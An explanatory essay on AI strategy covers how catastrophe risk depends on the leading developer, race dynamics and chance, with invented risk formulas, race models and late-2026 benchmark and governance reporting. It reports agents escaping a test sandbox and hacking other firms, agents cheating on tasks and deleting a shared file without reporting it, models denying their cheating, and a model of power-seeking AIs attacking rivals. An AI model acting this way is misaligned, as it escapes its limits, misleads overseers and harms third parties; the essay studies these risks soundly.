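# Making AI safety depend less on who builds advanced AI first, on competition and on chance

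## What it means for safety to depend on the developer, on competition and on chance

AI strategists disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, but many think the danger depends on which company or country builds the most capable systems first, how hard its rivals press it, how early the systems arrive, and luck. An outcome is contingent if it would have been different if another developer had led, competition had been weaker, or chance events had gone differently. Much work on AI strategy tries to make a safe outcome less contingent.

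Frontier developers are the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI systems of their time. In 2026 they include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their main product is the model, a program that contains billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers, through a very large computation on specialised chips, until the model predicts text well. Further training rewards the answers and actions that human or automatic graders prefer. Staff then test the model for dangerous abilities, add safeguards and decide whether to release it. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, so a great deal depends on the developer's judgement about how to train the model, how long to test it and what to do about a worrying result. Models now do part of the work. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's figure that its model Claude accounted for more than 80 percent of the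 code added to the company's codebase.

Strategists worry mainly about three kinds of catastrophe. In a loss of control, an AI system pursues aims that its developer did not intend, and people can no longer correct or stop it. Researchers call such a system "misaligned" and use "alignment" for the work of preventing this. In misuse, an AI system does what its user wants and helps them build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. In a seizure of power, a company, a faction or a government uses its superior AI to escape the control of courts, voters or other states.

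The developer's conduct affects all of these risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that the scope for misuse depends on the safeguards a developer installs and how it tests them, and that loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trains a model, how well it can look inside it and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. Amodei rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed probability of disaster. If it did, it would make no difference who the developer was. The link is even more direct for a seizure of power, because the developer, or the government that commands it, may be the one that seizes power.

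### Three sources of dependence

Safety depends on which developer leads if developers differ in caution, skill, security or aims. For example, either of two developers might be the first to reach a capability, on the same date and with rivals equally close behind. If tests showed signs of deception, one would delay the release by two months to trace the cause, while the other would train the model until the signs disappeared and then release it. The danger would differ between the two cases only because a different developer was in the lead.

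Competitive pressure acts on every developer, including careful ones, so replacing one leader with another would not remove it. The usual fear is that developers in a race, where arriving earlier brings a large advantage over rivals, will cut safety work to save time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, describes the result as a collective action problem in which every company invests less in safety than it would prefer, while their relative positions stay much the same.

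The harm from a race depends on the size of the leader's lead and of the safety tax. A lead is the time by which one developer is ahead of the next. A safety tax, a term that *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is the speed, money or performance that a developer gives up to make its system safer. A developer with a six-month lead can accept a safety tax of three months and still build advanced AI first, but one with a one-month lead cannot unless its rivals accept a safety tax too. Competition need not always work against safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can change the result, so the harm from a race must be established case by case.

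Safety also depends on timing and luck. The date at which very capable systems arrive determines how much alignment research exists by then and whether governments have rules and inspectors in place. Luck covers what nobody controls, such as which research bet pays off, or whether a flaw shows up while the damage is still small. On July 21, 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped their sealed test environment onto the internet and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, all to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), American state lawmakers called behaviour of this kind a "warning shot". It was lucky that this warning came with minimal damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*,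 Amodei (2026) argued that equally misaligned agents with greater capabilities could have done catastrophic harm.

These sources affect one another in practice, although in principle one can separate them by changing one at a time. For example, one could imagine a different developer in the lead under the same competitive pressure and with the same arrival date, or the same leader under less pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would shorten the time available for alignment work, so competition affects timing. It adds that a developer willing to abandon safety may arrive first, in which case competition also favors a less safe winner.

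### A formula and an invented example

A simple formula keeps the pieces apart. For each developer, let *p* be the chance that it is first to build a system capable of causing a catastrophe, and let *r* be the chance that a catastrophe follows if it is. The overall risk is the sum over all developers:

R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

In this example, developers A, B and C have a 50, 30 and 20 percent chance of being first, and their risks are 5, 20 and 40 percent. The numbers are invented and are not estimates for any real company. The table gives the overall risk at the start and after three different changes, with each developer's contribution in percentage points.

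| Case | A | B | C | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 50% × 5% = 2.5 | 30% × 20% = 6.0 | 20% × 40% = 8.0 | 16.5% |
| A's chance rises to 60% | 60% × 5% = 3.0 | 24% × 20% = 4.8 | 16% × 40% = 6.4 | 14.2% |
| A cap holds every risk to 10% | 50% × 5% = 2.5 | 30% × 10% = 3.0 | 20% × 10% = 2.0 | 7.5% |
| A and C trade chances | 20% × 5% = 1.0 | 30% × 20% = 6.0 | 50% × 40% = 20.0 | 27.0% |

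C contributes almost half of the starting risk although it is the least likely winner. Helping A slightly reduces the contributions of B and C, because their chances of winning fall proportionally, to 24 and 16 percent. The cap reduces risk far more because it lowers the large risks directly. In the last row, the race favours careless developers, and the total risk is 27 percent even though each developer is exactly as dangerous as before.

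Other numbers reverse the ranking. A cap of 35 percent affects only C and lowers the overall risk to 15.5 percent, compared with 14.2 percent from improving A's odds. The two measures lower the risk equally when the cap is 28.5 percent. A's chance would have to reach about 89 percent to match the 10 percent cap. Whether to back a careful developer or regulate all of them therefore depends on how far a real rule could lower the worst risks and how far anyone could shift the odds, which the example cannot show.

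Changing one number in the formula while holding the rest fixed can be misleading, because real developers may react to the change. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* finds, in a model of competing developers, that subsidising a much more safety-conscious developer often improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often do harm. In the example, A's better odds might frighten B and C into cutting corners. If that raised B's risk from 20 to 25 percent and C's from 40 to 50 percent, the overall risk would be 17 percent, slightly more than before anyone helped A.

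A careful company can also make its rivals more careful. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which such a company publishes safety methods that rivals adopt, and attracts recruits because it is careful, which makes rivals take notice. That would lower the risks of B and C. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, but that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

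The formula also leaves out what happens after the first system arrives. Asya Bergal's *AGI in a vulnerable world*, written for the research group AI Impacts, considers a case in which someone builds a safe system first but that system cannot protect the world from unsafe ones that follow soon afterwards. Bergal's reason for concern is that small teams tend to reproduce the results of large organisations with far fewer resources. If B's system followed A's and still carried its full 20 percent risk, A's caution would help very little even when A won, because that branch would contribute 12 points to the total instead of 2.5.

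### Lowering the average and narrowing the spread

The overall risk is the average of the developers' risks, weighted by each developer's chance of winning. The spread between those risks is separate, and a measure can change one without the other. Raising A's chance to 60 percent lowers the average, but the risk still ranges from 5 to 40 percent depending on who wins. The 10 percent cap lowers the average and also narrows the range to between 5 and 10 percent.

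Narrowing the spread in risk between developers does not necessarily make the world safer. If a rule left every developer with a risk of 16.5 percent, it would no longer matter who won, but the world would be as dangerous as before. If the rule left them all at 40 percent, the risk would more than double, even though it would not depend on who won.

The spread in risk matters because nobody knows the exact chances. Someone who did would need only the average. Without the cap, the overall risk in the example could be anywhere from 5 to 40 percent, depending on how badly one has misjudged the race. With the cap, it is between 5 and 10 percent whoever is ahead. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* makes a related argument about whole strategies. It examines a Google plan that works only if eight separate conditions all hold, and it prefers plans with several independent ways to succeed. If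 eight independent conditions are each 90 percent likely, the chance that all of them hold is only about 43 percent. Relying on the most careful developer to stay in front adds a condition of this kind.

People also disagree about how much the risk differs between developers. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, which implies a large gap between a careful developer and a reckless one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that a developer's blunders can make things much worse, and that safeguards handle most of the problems of today's systems. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges even Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate" for what is coming. If the risks in the formula were, say, 35, 38 and 40 percent to reflect that view, making A certain to win would reduce the overall risk only from 36.9 to 35 percent. Anyone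 who holds this view has much more reason to want every company to change than to care which one leads.

### From race models to the slowdown debate

Economists were modelling patent races by the late 1970s, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces today's models of AI competition back to that work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early model of an AI race, in which teams can get ahead by skimping on precautions. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised the idea that the first project to build a vastly superhuman system might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. In 2019 OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* warned that competition could lead companies to invest too little in safety.

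Calls to slow down came at first mostly from outside the companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking for a pause in giant AI experiments, which nobody heeded, as the institute's *Statement* (2026) concedes. A 2025 letter seeking a prohibition on superintelligence drew more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. In 2026 AI companies and their employees joined the calls. In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) likened to arms control. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. On September 12, within nine hours,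 Amodei, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reports the main counterargument, made by the former Trump official David Sacks among others, that slowing down lets adversaries without such scruples catch up.

### The families of remedies

The simplest proposal is a voluntary slowdown, in which a developer uses some of its lead for safety work. This lowers the developer's *r* but may also lower its *p*. According to Quartz, Anthropic argued that a pause by a single laboratory would change who leads the field without creating the wider deliberation that is needed.

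A second group of proposals aims to protect people no matter which developer leads. If researchers publish safety methods that are cheap enough for anyone to use, the safety tax falls for careless developers too. Other proposals would reduce developers' incentive to cut corners by making it less valuable to win the race or by reducing the number of competitors.

National laws can impose a common rule, meaning a limit or requirement that binds every competing developer at once. A developer who complies then loses no ground to rivals under the same rule. But a national law does not bind rivals abroad, so Sacks's objection still applies to them. Agreements between countries would extend a common rule across borders if each side could verify that the other was complying. *Pacing the Frontier* stated that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to pace the whole frontier deliberately,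 and asked the United States government to support an international effort to build them.

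## How much depends on which developer is first

If one developer's lead could grow until no rival mattered, the safety of advanced AI would depend almost entirely on that developer. The argument that this could happen is that once AI systems do AI research, the developer with the best systems would improve them fastest, so a lead of a few months could widen until nobody could close it. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom called this a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to take complete control of the world. That developer would choose the values its system acts on and the uses it permits, and nobody could reverse the choice. Politicians apply a similar belief to countries. "Whoever wins AI wins", President Trump told reporters in September 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

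The argument needs five assumptions, and any of them could be false.

| Assumption | What would make it false |
| --- | --- |
| The lead grows by itself, because better AI speeds up AI research | Rivals copy advances faster than the leader makes new ones, or scarce chips and slow experiments hold the leader back |
| The leader can overpower its rivals before they can defend themselves | Defence is quick, or the runner-up follows closely |
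| The leader is willing and free to use its advantage | The leader shares its system or its power, or a government takes the decision away |
| The developer determines what its system values and does | Alignment fails, and the system pursues aims that nobody chose |
| The result lasts | Later developers, governments or voters can undo it |

The fourth assumption affects how much it matters which developer is first. If nobody can control such a system, the result is bad whoever builds it. If every developer can control it, the only relevant difference between them is what they want to do with it. Caution and skill matter most when control is possible but difficult, because a careful developer would keep control and a careless one would lose it.

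### How large a lead would have to be

Two philosophers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, worked out when a lead would be long enough. They model two AI systems that seek power for themselves, the first of which attacks as soon as it can. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers an actor with no defence in place. After it comes into existence, each system needs the same preparation time before it is free to act and able to plan. The first system can strike after the preparation time plus the attack time. The second has a defence ready after its lag behind the first, plus the preparation time, plus the defence time. The preparation time cancels, and the first system ends up as the only power if

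attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 10. The first system needs a lead of more than 20 days. If an attack takes 12 days and a defence still takes 10, a lead of three days is enough. If defending takes longer than attacking, the first system wins without any lead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of someone who expects the lead to be months but attacks and defences to take days. With the probabilities they assign to that view, the chance of a single dominant system is at least 92 percent.

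Some simplifications in the basic model favour the first system. It assumes that every attack on an undefended rival succeeds, that the two systems cannot bargain, and that each knows which of them is ahead. A leader that thought its attack might fail, or did not know how close its rivals were, would have more reason to hold back. The model also assumes that the systems pursue their own goals. The same calculation would apply to a company with an obedient system, but the company would also need its staff and its government to cooperate. Nobody has measured attack or defence times for systems of this kind, so the lag is the only term in the model with any data.

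### The leads in late 2026

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it in November 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released eight days later, roughly tied it. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about one point every 26 days. The previous two leading models were also close, with OpenAI's at 166 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That gap equals about seven weeks of progress, but it is well within the margin of error. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model from April 2026, a range of about 156 to 167.

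Which model leads also depends on the test. Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics but behind in software engineering, where it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. The research firm SemiAnalysis tested newer models on 206 tasks in 11 fields. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but judged it bad at software engineering. A self-reinforcing lead would depend on how much a company's model speeds up its own AI research, which consists largely of writing software and running experiments. The company with the highest overall score may not have the model that does this best.

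Developers further back are months behind. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points, between January and May 2026. At the usual rate of progress, eight points would take nearly seven months to gain, so the lag depends on how one measures it. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

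Leads at the top stay short, and Mowshowitz's *AI #162* lists several ways followers catch up. They learn that a result is possible, hire the leader's engineers, work out the leader's methods from its published outputs, or train their own models directly on those outputs. Such copying counts against the first assumption in the table. So does the history of the index, in which Google DeepMind took the record from OpenAI in spring 2025 and lost it 16 days later.

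Mowshowitz also warns that the real gaps are larger than benchmark scores indicate. Companies that are behind tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and being a year behind now means being several model generations behind, when it used to mean half a generation. Better models also speed up the work of the companies that own them. Mowshowitz therefore expected Anthropic and OpenAI to pull away from the rest. On this view, neither of the two could easily leave the other behind.

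Public scores also leave out unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz, leaked documents revealed in spring 2026 that Anthropic had a model called Mythos, which was larger than any it then sold and was going first to people who defend computer systems. Meanwhile, an unreleased OpenAI model was solving open problems in mathematics. Two companies with nearly equal public scores could therefore be months apart, with either one ahead. The business professor Ethan Mollick argued that the first laboratory to build a superhuman system would keep it secret and use it to trade on the financial markets. Mowshowitz thought the laboratory would have far better uses for the system, which would also be a reason for secrecy.

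On the public evidence, no developer is close to a decisive advantage, and the best models do not yet replace the people needed to build their successors. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. But these measurements come from a period in which people still do much of the research. If AI systems took over most of it, leads could start to grow, and faster attacks would shorten the lead a developer needs for a decisive advantage.

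### How far developers differ in safety

Even a short lead matters if the developers at the front differ greatly in safety. The security company Gray Swan published a comparison in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records, among other things, how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating means fooling the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

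| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

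The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a model's developer is some guide to how often it cheats, but not a strong one. Google's models cheated at rates from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, which covers most of the table's range, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5. A developer's record can also change within months. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, and by November OpenAI had the model that cheats least.

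The ranking of developers also changes with the hazard. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting it. OpenAI was ahead again on chemical weapons. According to Gray Swan, a single attempt to get past the safeguards succeeded 1.4 percent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent with Gemini 4 Neon. Small differences mean little, since the error range for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

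These rates are only weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 78 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but that doesn't mean it is 78 times as likely to cause a disaster. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously, so the rates have some bearing on loss of control. But they don't measure what a developer would do if a much more capable system began to look dangerous.

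### Who can overrule management

That decision may depend on whether anyone can overrule the executives. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. A trust elects most of its board, but a single share held by a company belonging to the seven founders carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else, as Fortune reported when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Elon Musk owns xAI, and Google DeepMind's managers answer to Google's. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 but soon reinstated him, so the legal right to remove a chief executive may be of little use in a crisis.

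Written safety policies bind a company only as long as it keeps them. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) cites a Time report that Anthropic had replaced its main safety pledge with a non-binding framework that, in the company's words, "can and will change". Much then depends on the company's judgement, as it did in the release of Mythos. Anthropic held the model back mainly because of its cyber capabilities, but Mowshowitz notes that cybersecurity was not a major category in its policy at the time, although it is in OpenAI's and Google's. He calls the policy a "trust me" document and doubts that it adds much to the care Anthropic's staff already take. If he is right, a change of staff or owners could make the same company much less safe.

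Governments can overrule management too, and leading the field did not give Anthropic control over how the US government uses AI. The Department of Defense wanted Anthropic to relax its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the department designated it a supply-chain risk. A judge blocked the designation in March 2026, but in September an appeals court upheld a designation under a different law, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's refusal would not protect the public for long, because the government can turn to other suppliers, some of which would agree to almost anything.

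### When the first, the most careful or the least careful developer decides

The Pentagon could go to the most permissive supplier. Other dangers depend on different developers, so the importance of being first varies. If one system can gain a decisive advantage, its developer determines the outcome. If a good system can protect everyone, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before attackers use them, the most careful developer may determine it. If a single bad system can do worldwide harm, the least careful developer matters most, even if it is last.

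Open-weight models are the clearest case of the last kind. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can remove the models' guardrails. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The leading AI companies at the time could do little about this by being careful with their own models.

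The invented developers A, B and C from the previous section show how much the structure matters. Their risks of causing a catastrophe are 5, 20 and 40 percent, and their chances of being first are 50, 30 and 20 percent. The last column gives the risk if A, the most careful, drops out and the others' chances of being first rise in proportion.

| Who determines the outcome | Risk with A | Risk without A |
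| --- | --- | --- |
| The first developer decides | 16.5% | 28.0% |
| The most careful developer protects everyone | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Any developer can endanger everyone | 54.4% | 52.0% |

In the last row, the world is safe only if all three developers avoid a catastrophe. With A, the chance of that is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60, or 45.6 percent. If *n* developers each carry an independent risk *r*, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

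1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If five developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of a safety failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 23 percent. With ten such developers, it is about 40 percent. The total is also about 23 percent if four developers are at 1 percent and one is at 20 percent. Bringing the careless developer down to 1 percent would lower the total to about 5 percent, while making the four careful ones perfectly safe would lower it only to 20 percent.

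The formula assumes that failures are independent, but developers use similar methods and copy one another, so a flaw in one system may also be in the rest. Suppose that five developers each have a 5 percent risk, and that 3 points of it come from a flaw that would affect all five. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 13 percent, compared with 23 percent if failures were independent. If the whole risk came from a shared flaw, that chance would be only 5 percent. But the chance that all five fail together rises from about one in three million to 3 percent in the first case and 5 percent in the second. Shared flaws make it less likely that any system fails, but more likely that no sound system is left to protect people from the bad ones.

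There is some evidence that frontier models share flaws. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five of them on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. The institute had not prompted any model to cheat, and it counted an action as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. It used another AI model to find the cases and treats its counts as minimums because that model can miss some. The result does not show that the five models share a flaw that could cause a catastrophe, but it would be rash to treat their failures as independent.

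Shared flaws also weaken an argument that several powerful systems are safer than one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new system has a 10 percent chance of being aligned with human values. If a single system dominates, there is only a 10 percent chance that it is aligned, whereas in a large population about a tenth of the systems would be aligned and might protect humanity. They accept that constant conflict between the systems could reverse this advantage. The advantage could also disappear if every developer trained its systems in the same faulty way, because the whole population might then be misaligned.

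### The strategy of putting a careful developer in front

Anthropic's founders concluded that a safety-minded company should be among the leading AI developers. Dubach divides the reasoning into two parts. First, powerful AI will arrive whether or not safety-minded companies build it, so they have to stay at the frontier. Second, once they are there, they can draw rivals into the "race to the top" that Amodei describes.

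The first half of the reasoning is persuasive if the outcome depends only on the first developer. In the invented example, the risk rises from 16.5 to 28 percent when A drops out, because A's chances of winning go to more dangerous developers. The first half is much less persuasive if any developer can endanger everyone. A's presence then raises the risk by 2.4 percentage points, because A is one more developer that might fail, and A makes the world safer only if the second half of the reasoning also holds. If A's example lowered B's risk from 20 to 15 percent and C's from 40 to 35 percent, the total risk would be 47.5 percent, compared with 52 percent without A.

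The evidence for a race to the top is mixed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's, but Dubach points out that similar regulatory pressure could have produced all of them, so the resemblance does not prove that Anthropic's example worked. Dubach suggests comparing how fast safety practices and capabilities spread, and judged in May 2026 that capabilities were spreading faster. This is one commentator's estimate, but the comparison is the right one because a company at the frontier spreads both.

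One objection to a careful company trying to lead is that every company can claim to be the careful one. OpenAI can point to its models' rate of cheating, Google to its models' resistance to prompt injection, and Anthropic to its refusal to drop its limits on military use. If each concludes that the world is safer when it leads, they all have a reason to race. Acts that require a company to give something up are better evidence than statements. In November 2023 OpenAI's board offered Amodei the job of chief executive or a merger with Anthropic. He refused both, which Dubach regards as the largest sacrifice available to him as a signal of sincerity. But a sincere company can still be wrong about its own safety, and outside inspection is a better check on that. Amodei promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", and Altman said OpenAI would commit to something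 similar.

Another objection is that a careful entrant intensifies the race by bringing in more money and talent and giving its rivals another competitor. Dubach adds that rivals have less reason to imitate Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for their customers. The usual reply is that the race would go on without the careful company. In the invented example, if the first developer decides the outcome, A should leave only if its departure would ease the race enough to cut B's and C's risks by more than about 41 percent. An effect that large seems unlikely now that several rich companies are competing. It may have been more plausible when the field was small, so the case against founding a new frontier company is stronger than the case for closing an existing one.

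Jacob Coxon spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which Coxon had considered the more cautious of the two. Coxon left the industry in September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly", Coxon wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel. If Coxon is right, the most careful company differs too little from its main rival to justify helping either one win. On October 8, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged staff who put safety first to quit.

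Whether leaving helps depends on what those employees do and who replaces them. Employees who train more capable models speed up the race, however worried they are, and resigning in public may alert voters and lawmakers. Those who can delay a dangerous release are harder to replace, and if they all left, the people who worry least would run the frontier companies. Amodei answered the broader charge in an essay four days after Coxon's statement. Amodei wrote that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, that building it too fast was reckless, and that Anthropic had "sought a middle way". Amodei also conceded that the risks now called for "even more prudence".

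## How competition leads developers to take more risk

A company that wants to be careful may still take more risk when a rival is close behind. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up a major safety pledge, which was to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that pausing would not help anyone while rivals carried on. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini had overtaken ChatGPT on important benchmarks, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and moved resources from planned products to competing with Google. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors.

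These cases don't prove that competition made anyone less safe. A company may blame its rivals for a decision it would have made anyway, and a rushed product isn't necessarily dangerous. Researchers have therefore used mathematical models to work out when competition alone would change a developer's choice, and two researchers paid people to play a game that simulates a race.

### Trading safety for speed

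In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, several teams compete to build the first advanced AI, which is so powerful that only the winner's system matters. The model has five parts:

- There are *n* teams.
- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. When µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race. When it is small, a team can win by skimping on precautions.
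- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's system is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* stands for enmity. At 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

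Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation, because a laboratory can know its budget and staff without knowing how hard AI is to build. All the teams then face the same choice. In the model's Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, every team picks the same *s* and wins with probability 1/*n*.

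To find that level, imagine that one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*, and the expected gain from the cut is ε × *se*/µ. The cut also has a cost. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. The team has no reason to change its safety when the gain equals the cost:

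se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least *en*, the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams, µ = 1.5 and *e* = 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.75 and a 25 percent risk of disaster. With five teams, safety drops to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70 percent. Each of the five is less likely to win, so its own skipped precautions are less likely to harm it, but skipping them improves its chances of winning by as much as before. Less enmity reduces the risk. With two teams and *e* = 0.5, *en* is 1, which is less than µ, so the risk is zero.

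### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability *x* then chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams and *e* = 1, each team's safety is half its capability. The stronger of two teams has an average capability of 1 when µ is 1.5, so the winner's average safety is 0.5 and the risk is 50 percent.

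The risk is twice as high as before because strong teams use part of their advantage to be safer. A team that is 0.4 ahead in capability is only 0.2 ahead in score. Because the scores are closer together, a small cut in safety is twice as likely to change who wins, so every team has more reason to cut safety.

If everyone's capability is public, the danger depends on the gap, Δ, between the best two teams. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning this way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, the most safety it can have without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. If *e* is 1, meaning the runner-up gets no value from the leader's win, and the gap is 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and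 the risk of disaster is 70 percent.

The table gives the risk of disaster when µ is 1.5.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% | 70% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 33% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 30% | 75% |

With two teams, public information is slightly more dangerous than private information at full enmity (*e* = 1) and slightly less dangerous at half enmity (*e* = 0.5), because halving enmity makes complete safety much more likely only when information is public. With public information, the leader is completely safe if its capability exceeds the other team's by at least *e*. Halving *e* raises the chance of such a lead from 11 to 44 percent. With private information, a team needs a capability of at least *e*(*n* − 1) + 1 to be completely safe, where *n* is the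 number of teams. Halving *e* lowers this threshold only from 2 to 1.5, and no team's capability can exceed 1.5.

Adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. If teams know no team's capability, or every team's, adding teams always raises the risk.

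### One winner and one decision

The result for public information implies that two developers who know they are level would take almost no precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly level on public benchmarks in November 2026, yet both tested their AI systems and built safeguards, so the model must leave out something important.

When a model of AI competition assumes a single winner, even a tiny lead can be worth the whole prize. The 2018 essay *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* points out that if whoever spends slightly more on capabilities is certain to win, a developer that is just behind can capture the whole prize by accepting slightly more danger. It has much less reason to do this if the same change only improves its odds a little. A comment on the essay adds that the runner-up in a real market can still earn a great deal, which also makes a small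 lead less valuable.

The teams also choose their level of safety only once. Real developers choose again with each model, after seeing what their rivals did and whether earlier systems behaved badly. Repetition could help, because a developer can respond to a rival's caution by being more cautious itself, but it could also lead developers to respond to each small cut in safety with another.

Finally, in the model, safety work always slows a developer down. Some safety work does this in practice, such as holding back a finished AI model for tests. But training an AI model to follow instructions also makes it easier to sell. Competition pushes developers to do more of the safety work that also makes their products more useful.

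Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the first of these assumptions by adding luck. Two states race, and each one's performance *k* is again its capability minus its safety. The chance that state 1 wins is

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

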